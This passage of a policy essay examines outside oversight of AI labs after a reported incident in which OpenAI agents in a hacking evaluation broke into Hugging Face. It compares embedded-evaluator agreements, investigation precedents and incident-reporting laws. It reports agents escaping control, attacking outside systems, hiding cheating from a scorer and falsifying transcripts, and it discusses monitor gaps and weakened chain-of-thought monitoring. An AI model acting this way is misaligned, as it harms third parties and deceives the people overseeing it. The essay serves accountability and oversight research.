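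The public learned far less than OpenAI did. The reviewers gave the company a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose the redactions. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that METR said OpenAI had redacted some findings, but readers don't know which ones. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, citing CNBC, reports that the reviewers said they had never intended the pilot to provide full public transparency.

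Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of the gaps in a monitor would help anyone trying to get past it. That justifies withholding technical details, but it's a much weaker reason for not telling readers where OpenAI had made cuts.

The summary was published on October 22, but the reviewers assessed the system only as it stood on or before July 21, and OpenAI was expanding its monitoring during their visit. Outsiders can therefore learn little from the pilot about OpenAI's later claim that its improved monitoring would have caught the July agents before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second, broader review of its monitoring by METR, but as of November they had not settled its scope.

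### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced the first phase of its embedded programme on November 16, with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research is to send six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
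- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. Within that run, it can set its own priorities.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is to spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. A longer assessment, of about eight weeks, should follow in early 2027.
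- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they run, is to help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

Mowshowitz thought all four were good choices, but that Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work. He pointed out that none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is a serious omission after an incident in which staff saw the agents misbehaving and let the test continue. According to Mowshowitz, METR had asked to analyse internal incidents and used Hugging Face as its example. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than METR's proposal.

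The company presented the programme as part of its commitments under an accord that several AI developers had signed with the White House. Mowshowitz noticed that the company didn't mention Altman's September promise. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's, although it would see internal information that outside evaluators had not generally been able to see before.

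### Talking to employees

Apollo's access differs most clearly from "employee-like access" in whom its assessors can talk to at OpenAI. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, they can discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised, although Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

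Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an authorised engineer says that a manager overruled a request to stop a test. Apollo could look for confirmation in the records it has. If it found none, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the claim. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how that limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

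The messages that staff sent each other at the time would be the most likely place to find confirmation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the service OpenAI's employees use for such messages. In the NPR report, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, she also says that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. She values interviews because employees can tell assessors what they have overlooked.

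In response, Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

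Altman had already described the access he intended to give, though nobody has standardised this kind of work and a first attempt may reasonably start small. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalled watching outside auditors bargain over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

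OpenAI fired Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in the autumn. Hindustan Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company suspected them of leaking information about the design of its models to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this and say the company never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigators after the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

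All three have a grievance against their former employer, so their view of its motives calls for some caution. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the firings. Either way, employees who meet an assessor in the corridor now know that colleagues lost their jobs after talking to an outsider through unapproved channels, so they will probably say less, even about things the rules allow.

### How Anthropic's terms compare

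Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

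METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require cuts in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a cut without revealing the removed material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues.

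These terms apply only to METR. Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and METR is the only evaluator at the top one. Evaluators at the middle level will see less than METR but will be able to publish without approval. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is working on the lowest-level terms as it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

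Anthropic did not offer such generous terms at first. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

| | OpenAI's monitoring pilot | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Two people, three weeks | Six people, four months | Six weeks | Six people |
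| Subject | Monitoring system as of July 21 | Whether models subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI's alignment tests | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management |
| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Approved staff | Researchers who can provide context | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
| Main limits on access | Escorts on site; OpenAI's devices only | Agreed claims, models and periods | Selected models and tests; OpenAI decides on further requests | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture |
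| Publication | Broad summary; no independent disclosure of cuts | Two reports; Apollo can explain how cuts affect them | Report on released models only; Transluce can say if restrictions affected its conclusions | No veto; METR can dispute cuts publicly |

METR's role at Anthropic comes much closer to what Altman promised than anything OpenAI announced in November. The most important difference is that METR can examine incidents and practices as well as models. If a security alert led Anthropic's staff to a misbehaving agent, METR could ask what they did about it and publish its view of their answer.

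Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison explains the purpose well, but METR is less independent than a bank examiner. The examiner works for a public authority, and the bank can't choose the examiner or end the examination, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could decline to invite it again.

Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture also matters because architecture can affect how well a model can be monitored. OpenAI's fired researchers said they had warned internally about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. Chain-of-thought monitoring works only if a model writes out reasoning that a monitor can follow. A design that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out would weaken that safeguard, and an evaluator who could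 not examine the design might have trouble explaining why. One person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

### The dispute of early December

Within three weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's entire scope as part of training one model. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, says outside experts thought this would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act as their developers intend.

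Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. According to Chen, the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, the transcripts, the monitors and staff, and Apollo could request more. A member of OpenAI's technical staff known as roon said that the "part" in question was the full training run of the company's next frontier model (Elbadil, 2026).

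Meinke and Chen could both be describing the same access. The disputed material comes from OpenAI's most computing-intensive reinforcement learning run to date, but Apollo can still regard it as one stage in training one model. OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate, and neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused.

Whether the material is enough depends on what Apollo has to establish. OpenAI's announcement divided the assessment into four claims:

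1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo could learn a lot about the first claim from the transcripts and rewards of one very large run, at least for that model. With intermediate versions of the model and the monitors' records, it could make progress on the second and fourth. It would need other records to judge the third, because a training run can't show what models did when OpenAI's employees used them for work. A reviewer who sees only one run may also miss a pattern that develops across several. Such a reviewer could, for example, have misunderstood the messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another in Artifactory.

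Nightingale's researchers wrote in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and "insufficient" for what Apollo has to verify. They expected Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company had put safety into practice, not only into words, which doesn't address the complaint about the scope of the access.

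OpenAI could still resolve the dispute by giving Apollo more access. Its announcement described access for a "first stage", and Chen spoke of initial access, so OpenAI may intend to provide more later. A firm date for the second stage would make that easier to believe, because Apollo has only four months.

The argument showed the value of one of Apollo's terms. OpenAI agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as an essential part of the pilot. Because Apollo used this right, outsiders learned about a possible gap while there was still time to close it. After the Hugging Face attack, they didn't learn how much data the investigators had lacked until the report came out. Chen's irritation suggests that using this right may strain the relationship, but an evaluator that never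 used it would be much less useful to the public.

### What deeper access costs

An embedded evaluator gives up some independence in exchange for a closer view. OpenAI and Anthropic choose the organisations that evaluate them, and OpenAI must also approve the individuals Transluce sends. Financial ties are easier to deal with. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, so they cannot hold its shares or receive its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

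Evaluators' dependence on being invited back is harder to remove, and the Hugging Face investigators admitted that it had influenced their report. A team that spends months in a company's offices has more to lose by offending the company, although it also has more chances to notice when the company is wrong.

Companies worry that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, and METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. This concern justifies keeping model weights and some technical methods out of reports. Reports should still disclose who could stop a test, how long an alert went unanswered, and whether anyone checked a repair, because a competitor would gain very little from these details.

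The restrictions on Transluce would matter most in a case like Hugging Face. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. If it found that OpenAI's tests had missed dangerous behaviour in an unreleased research model, like the one behind most of the July attack, its public report would have to leave that out. The full findings would go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can also take disagreements about access and redactions there. This gives the committee a source of information other than OpenAI's managers, but the public would still have to trust the committee to act on it.

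## What would an investigation need in order to judge control?

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its models' part in the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed a regular way to investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the plan. AI companies would keep a systematic log of serious incidents in which agents acted against people's intentions, and would investigate the worst of them in depth. Outside researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely. In May, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents deliberately went against their users' wishes, for example by escaping a sandbox or inventing results.

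### What METR wants to find out

Investigators would first examine what the agents did, thought and concealed, much as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. They would also establish which safeguards were active and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause of the behaviour in training and assess whether the developer's planned fix would address it.

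Investigators can't answer these questions from transcripts alone. METR wants them to be able to run the models, put them back in a similar situation and see whether they misbehave again. Investigators would also interview staff and search the training data with automated classifiers to see how often similar incidents happened there. The most thorough investigation would include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how it affected the model. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to establish the basic facts.

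One reason to investigate a model's motives is that a bad action can have an innocent explanation, and a developer that misreads the motive may fix the wrong thing. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about such investigations, researchers who have looked closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found benign reasons for it.

But METR's questions are almost entirely about models, as the title of its plan, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, makes fairly clear. They don't cover who at the company saw a warning, how that person interpreted it, or who could have stopped the test. An investigator could answer every question on the list without finding out whether the company was in control. Determining that requires a review of the company's security and management, and ordinary cybersecurity provides a useful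 precedent.

### The board that judged Microsoft

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people who used Microsoft's Exchange Online. They had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, which let them forge the digital tokens that identify a user who has already logged in. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but put it off.

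The US government gave the case to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, which published its findings in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board gathered evidence from 20 organisations over about seven months. Microsoft gave it extensive briefings and written answers. The board also interviewed other large cloud companies about their security and judged Microsoft mainly against their practices. It found that they had controls that Microsoft lacked, which was evidence that those controls were feasible.

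The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. It gave seven reasons, several of which went beyond the stolen key. One was that in 2021 Microsoft let an employee's laptop from a company it had just bought connect to its network without noticing that hackers had compromised it. The board also took into account a separate break-in that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, although it had no mandate to investigate it.

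Two of the grounds resemble OpenAI's case. A customer, the State Department, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, much as Hugging Face noticed its break-in before OpenAI did. Microsoft also wrote in a September 2023 post that it had probably found the root cause, admitted to the board in November that this was wrong, and corrected the post only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. The METR and Redwood investigators had no mandate to press OpenAI in the same way about its July statement, which gave the impression that its own team had caught the break-in.

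Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the key was stolen but still didn't know the answer when the board reported. The board could still judge the company because it knew that Microsoft had kept an old key in service, lacked controls that others had, and missed the intrusion. Investigators could likewise judge OpenAI's control without first establishing why its agents tried to break into Hugging Face.

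A similar board for AI would find it harder to compare a company with its competitors. That comparison works only if some competitors do the job well, and several AI developers also left the logs of their cyber evaluations largely unread. The board would need a second standard, such as published guidance on incident response, or it might excuse a weakness because every developer shared it.

The board also had no power to compel evidence. Microsoft cooperated fully, but other companies might not. When Representative Casar asked OpenAI for its logs in the summer of 2026, the company replied without them, and his office could do little more than write again to call the response "insufficient".

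The Cyber Safety Review Board was easy to dismantle because a presidential order had created it. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were reviewing Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve. He knew the case well because he had served on the board, but he gave his impression within weeks of its report, when it was too early to tell whether the repairs had worked.

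### How air accident investigators work

Under the international rules for civil aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability, which courts and regulators can do separately. A mechanic who expects an interview to lead to a lawsuit will say as little as possible, and the same fault may then cause another fatal accident.

In the United States, Congress gave this work to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency. It can take possession of wreckage and flight recorders, inspect a company's records and compel witnesses to testify. Airlines and manufacturers know the equipment best, so they lend the agency engineers, but they can't send lawyers or insurers. The agency alone decides the probable cause. People suing for damages can't use its final report as evidence, but they can use much of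 the factual record behind it.

The NTSB can still criticise a company severely. In the United Airlines DC-10 accident of 1989, an engine broke up because of a crack in a fan disk. The NTSB said the probable cause was that United's inspection procedures took too little account of human limitations, so inspectors had missed the crack. An investigation of OpenAI would have to ask a similar question, because OpenAI's staff also looked at a warning and misjudged it, and an investigator would want to know what made that mistake likely.

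The NTSB's approach would need some changes to work for AI companies. The law requires airliners to carry recorders, whereas an AI company largely decides which logs to keep. A full NTSB report tends to take one to two years, and by then a developer may have replaced the models and much of the test environment. The NTSB partly makes up for this delay by publishing the basic facts after about a month, much as METR suggests for AI. The NTSB cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but it publicly tracks whether they do.

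### Trade secrets and lawsuits

When companies object to letting investigators in, they usually say they have secrets to protect. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute answered this objection with a comparison to nuclear and aircraft systems. According to The Indian Express, she also complained that AI companies often ignore safety and security protocols that other industries established long ago.

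Her comparison convincingly rebuts the claim that secrecy makes inspection impossible. But nuclear and aviation firms have to let inspectors in, because a reactor needs a licence and crash investigators have a legal right to the evidence. The law also sets out in advance how secrets are handled. The NTSB, for example, can publish a secret if public safety requires it, after giving the owner a chance to object. AI companies currently have to trust each evaluator's promises of confidentiality.

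AI companies have some reason to worry about showing investigators how they train their models. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the company had "redacted a lot" from the report. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and might also show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. A good training idea may be short enough to fit in a paragraph, unlike an aircraft engine's design, which fills thousands of drawings, so an investigator who read it would still know it after the investigation ended.

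Evaluators can be hacked too. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its servers, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name.

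METR's work on Anthropic also suggests how to publish conclusions without revealing secrets. METR read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it then said publicly that the published version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Readers got an important judgement, though they had to take METR's word for it. An incident investigator could do the same where the evidence includes training methods, but most of what happened after a security alert involves no such secrets.

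Legal liability may be the harder problem. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that by September, 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve evidence and 42 attorneys general had opened a broader inquiry. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) told the company that some of what it had disclosed could be considered a federal crime. Lawyers for a company in that position will be reluctant to let engineers speak freely to an outsider whose notes a prosecutor might demand.

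Legal privilege could weaken even a generous access agreement. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can remove legally privileged information. A company generally can't make an old chat message privileged by handing it to a lawyer. But if its lawyers run the inquiry after an incident, privilege may well cover the interviews and analysis, which an investigator would most want to compare with the original records. In aviation, independent investigators conduct their own interviews, so they depend less on the company's.

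### Graded audits

An investigation starts only after something has gone wrong, but audits could examine the same procedures earlier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a system of such audits. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former head of policy at OpenAI who launched a non-profit institute, AVERI, to promote the idea.

Auditors would use confidential information to check a company's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* extends this to internal use of models, information security and how a company makes safety decisions. In the spring of 2026, such an auditor could have asked OpenAI who was allowed to stop a cyber evaluation on a Saturday, and might have found no clear answer.

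The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", and a higher level justifies more confidence in the findings. Level 1 involves some outside testing with limited access, much like the evaluations AI companies already allow, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Level 4 is meant to be "treaty-grade". The levels are useful because they would stop companies from using "audit" for everything from a week with a finished model to months among the staff.

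If Level 1, the recommended baseline, is roughly what companies already allowed, a company could probably meet it without anyone looking at how staff handle alerts. An investigation would need one of the higher levels to judge control.

The industry has been more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, said in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but can't replace them. That is true, since an auditor who visits once a year can't respond to an alert at night. But the report didn't cover wider auditing practices, which would include most of the questions about staff and management.

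### Seven requirements

Together, these precedents and proposals suggest that an investigation of control needs the following:

1. A scope that includes the decisions of staff and managers, and that investigators can widen when the evidence leads elsewhere. Microsoft's reviewers could consider a laptop from 2021. OpenAI's outside investigators mostly had one week.
2. Evidence that the company freezes as soon as it suspects an incident, including alerts, staff messages and a working copy of each model. OpenAI encrypted its research model and locked it away after the attack, so investigators may still be able to run it. Agents can also tamper with records, which is why METR argued in October that companies should protect their logging tools as security-critical systems.
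3. Private interviews with anyone the investigators choose, and protection for employees who speak to them.
4. The right to publish conclusions that the company dislikes, and to tell readers where it has made cuts.
5. People who understand AI training, incident response and how organisations make mistakes, and enough of them to do the work.
6. Money that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.
7. A later check, by someone outside the company, that the repairs work.

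Competent investigators may be the hardest requirement to meet. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of the six METR researchers at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He has seen small teams in ordinary security audits find real faults in the areas they had time to reach and leave the rest unexamined. A small team could investigate a single incident, which is a narrower task than auditing a whole company, but only if it includes people who have run an incident response themselves.

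Funding is a problem even for organisations that try hard to stay independent. METR refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies but still uses free computing credit from the companies themselves. AVERI accepts donations from such employees. Brundage told The Decoder (*Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*) that these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Even if they do, they work for the companies that AVERI wants auditors to examine.

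Commercial ties are more worrying. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly to work as an embedded evaluator, although the two already ran a joint business group. Anthropic later said its evaluators can't receive its funding, which seems to prohibit such payments unless the rule applies only to some evaluators. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

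Microsoft set itself a good standard for later checks. It asked its teams to prove how the key could have been stolen, that the same theft could no longer happen, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. An outside investigator could ask for the same three proofs after any repair, then return some months later to test them.

### The decision of June 27

To judge the on-call staff's advice that the ExploitGym run didn't need to stop, an investigator would need quite ordinary evidence.

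| Question | Records | People |
|---|---|---|
| What did staff know when they gave the advice? | The alert, the incident ticket, and messages and call notes from that day | The responders who traced the scanning |
| Why did they think the test could continue? | Written guidance for on-call staff; earlier alerts from cyber evaluations and what staff did about them | The on-call staff who gave the advice |
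| Who made the decision? | Rules on who could halt a test; the approval for this run | Whoever received the advice; the researcher in charge of the run |
| What would a closer look have found? | Artifactory's access logs and list of accounts for June 26 and 27 | The engineers who ran Artifactory |
| Did they know about the May sighting? | Messages from the team that saw agents reach the internet | Members of that team; the leaders of the July 5 response |
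| Did deadlines influence them? | Release schedules; employees' emails to executives about monitoring, and the replies | The employees who sent the warnings; the executives who answered |

Senator Josh Hawley has called it "reckless" that OpenAI didn't act more drastically once researchers knew its agents had gone rogue, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He may be right, but an investigator would first have to establish what the staff knew on June 27, including whether they realised the agents controlled Artifactory.

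The earlier alerts would be especially informative. Suppose the same tool had flagged cyber evaluations 40 times that spring and staff had let every test continue. The June advice would have been normal practice, and the fault would lie mostly with the managers who had allowed it to develop. If staff had stopped most of the other tests, the investigator would need to find out what was different this time. A history of false alarms wouldn't by itself excuse the advice. The State Department's analysts had seen false alarms from the rule that detected the Microsoft intrusion, and they still followed up the alert.

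The warning looks clearer now than it did at the time because everyone involved knows the outcome. To correct for this, the investigator could remove OpenAI's name and the outcome from the June 27 ticket, show it to on-call engineers at other companies, and ask whether they would have stopped the test. If most would have stopped it, OpenAI's staff fell below ordinary practice. If most would have let it run, the problem extends beyond OpenAI, and other developers would have reason to rewrite their own instructions before the next alert.

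## What do laws and public authorities require after an incident?

An investigator could get the records and interviews about June 27 only if OpenAI agreed to provide them or a law required it to. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require the largest companies to let auditors in. But it is doubtful that California's law, which was already in force in July 2026, required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

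### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

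- Someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, alters them or copies them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

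California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. California's damage threshold is much lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, but very few break-ins would reach even California's threshold.

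SB 53 also gives some legal force to companies' promises by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework or a materially misleading statement about compliance. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law also can't make a vague promise precise, so Stein-Perlman's complaint about OpenAI's framework would still apply.

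The law protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the problem. This list does not include embedded evaluators. For example, an OpenAI engineer who told Apollo's assessors about an ignored alert could not rely on this protection, though other whistleblower laws might help.

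New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk (2026). Its text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's four kinds of incident almost word for word but allows only 72 hours for a report. The 72 hours begin when the developer decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't gain time by delaying a formal decision.

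Reports in New York will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and large developers have to pay for that office. The maximum penalty there is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California and New York both also require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In California a company can set a different reasonable schedule itself, while in New York the office has to agree to it.

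### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", but gives no number of days. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) supplies the deadlines:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
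| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time limit starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

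act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the code is voluntary, but that the Commission considers it an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. OpenAI is among the signatories, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Commission published a template for the reports on November 4, 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) records. It has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal thinks it remains to be seen whether that will hold in practice.

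The final report must include a root cause analysis. Like METR's list of questions, the analysis deals mainly with the model's outputs, the inputs it received, and the safeguards that failed or that it got around. The code doesn't explicitly require signatories to report who saw an alert and decided to let a test continue. But they must keep records of their "key decisions" in assessing and reducing systemic risk, and show them to the AI Office on request. If the July 7 restart was such a decision, European officials could ask how OpenAI made it.

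The code also calls for a senior executive who oversees risk management and has no responsibility for research or product development. When two OpenAI employees warned about monitoring, such an executive might have responded differently from someone responsible for meeting a release date.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

On July 20, OpenAI linked its models to the attack. The table counts from that date and treats New York's law as if it had been in force. It also assumes that the models were large enough for each law to apply.

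| Rules | Report due by | Does the break-in fit the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | August 4 | Doubtful |
| New York, RAISE Act | July 23 | Doubtful, for the same reasons |
| EU code of practice | July 25 | Probably, though the AI Act's own definition is narrower |

The agents' conduct closely matches what SB 53 describes, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and had escaped OpenAI's control. But the consequences don't match, because the law covers stolen weights and loss of control only when they cause death or injury, and nobody died or was injured.

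The two remaining categories are harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception. On the most natural reading, a risk of $1 billion in damage materialises only when damage on that scale occurs, and no published account of the break-in suggests a loss close to that. It would stretch the wording to count smaller harm because the event could easily have become a catastrophe, though a regulator might argue for this on the grounds that the agents held credentials that would have let them do far more.

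Deception is the stronger argument for a report. Agents tried to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer and falsified parts of some transcripts. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably doesn't apply, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. But OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor, and that the tampering it saw did not affect its monitors' logs. It could also dispute that the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

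The deadline would also be uncertain. If OpenAI first learned of the falsified transcripts from METR and Redwood Research, whose last visit ended on August 16, California's 15-day deadline could have been as late as August 31, seven weeks after the break-in began. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't use a records request to find out whether OpenAI filed one.

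New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so it might not cover an unreleased research model running entirely on computers outside the state.

The European code fits the break-in much better because it names cyberattacks and doesn't require a billion dollars in damage. If OpenAI's staff already suspected their own models when they found clues over the weekend of July 18 and 19, as Reuters' sources described, the deadline would have been a day or two earlier. OpenAI made a public statement on July 21, before all of these dates, so it should have been able to report on time.

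Even so, a European report was not clearly required. The code's glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Cybersecurity breaches aren't on the list, so the case for a required report would have to rest on an argument such as that copying private data and source code seriously harmed property.

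The code does not settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*. The Commission has drafted guidance on the term "serious incident", but according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, the draft applies only to high-risk AI systems, which have separate reporting rules. It is also uncertain how far the reporting duty applies to a model that a company has never released. The code covers a model's "entire lifecycle", which favours reporting, and some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol rather than the research model.

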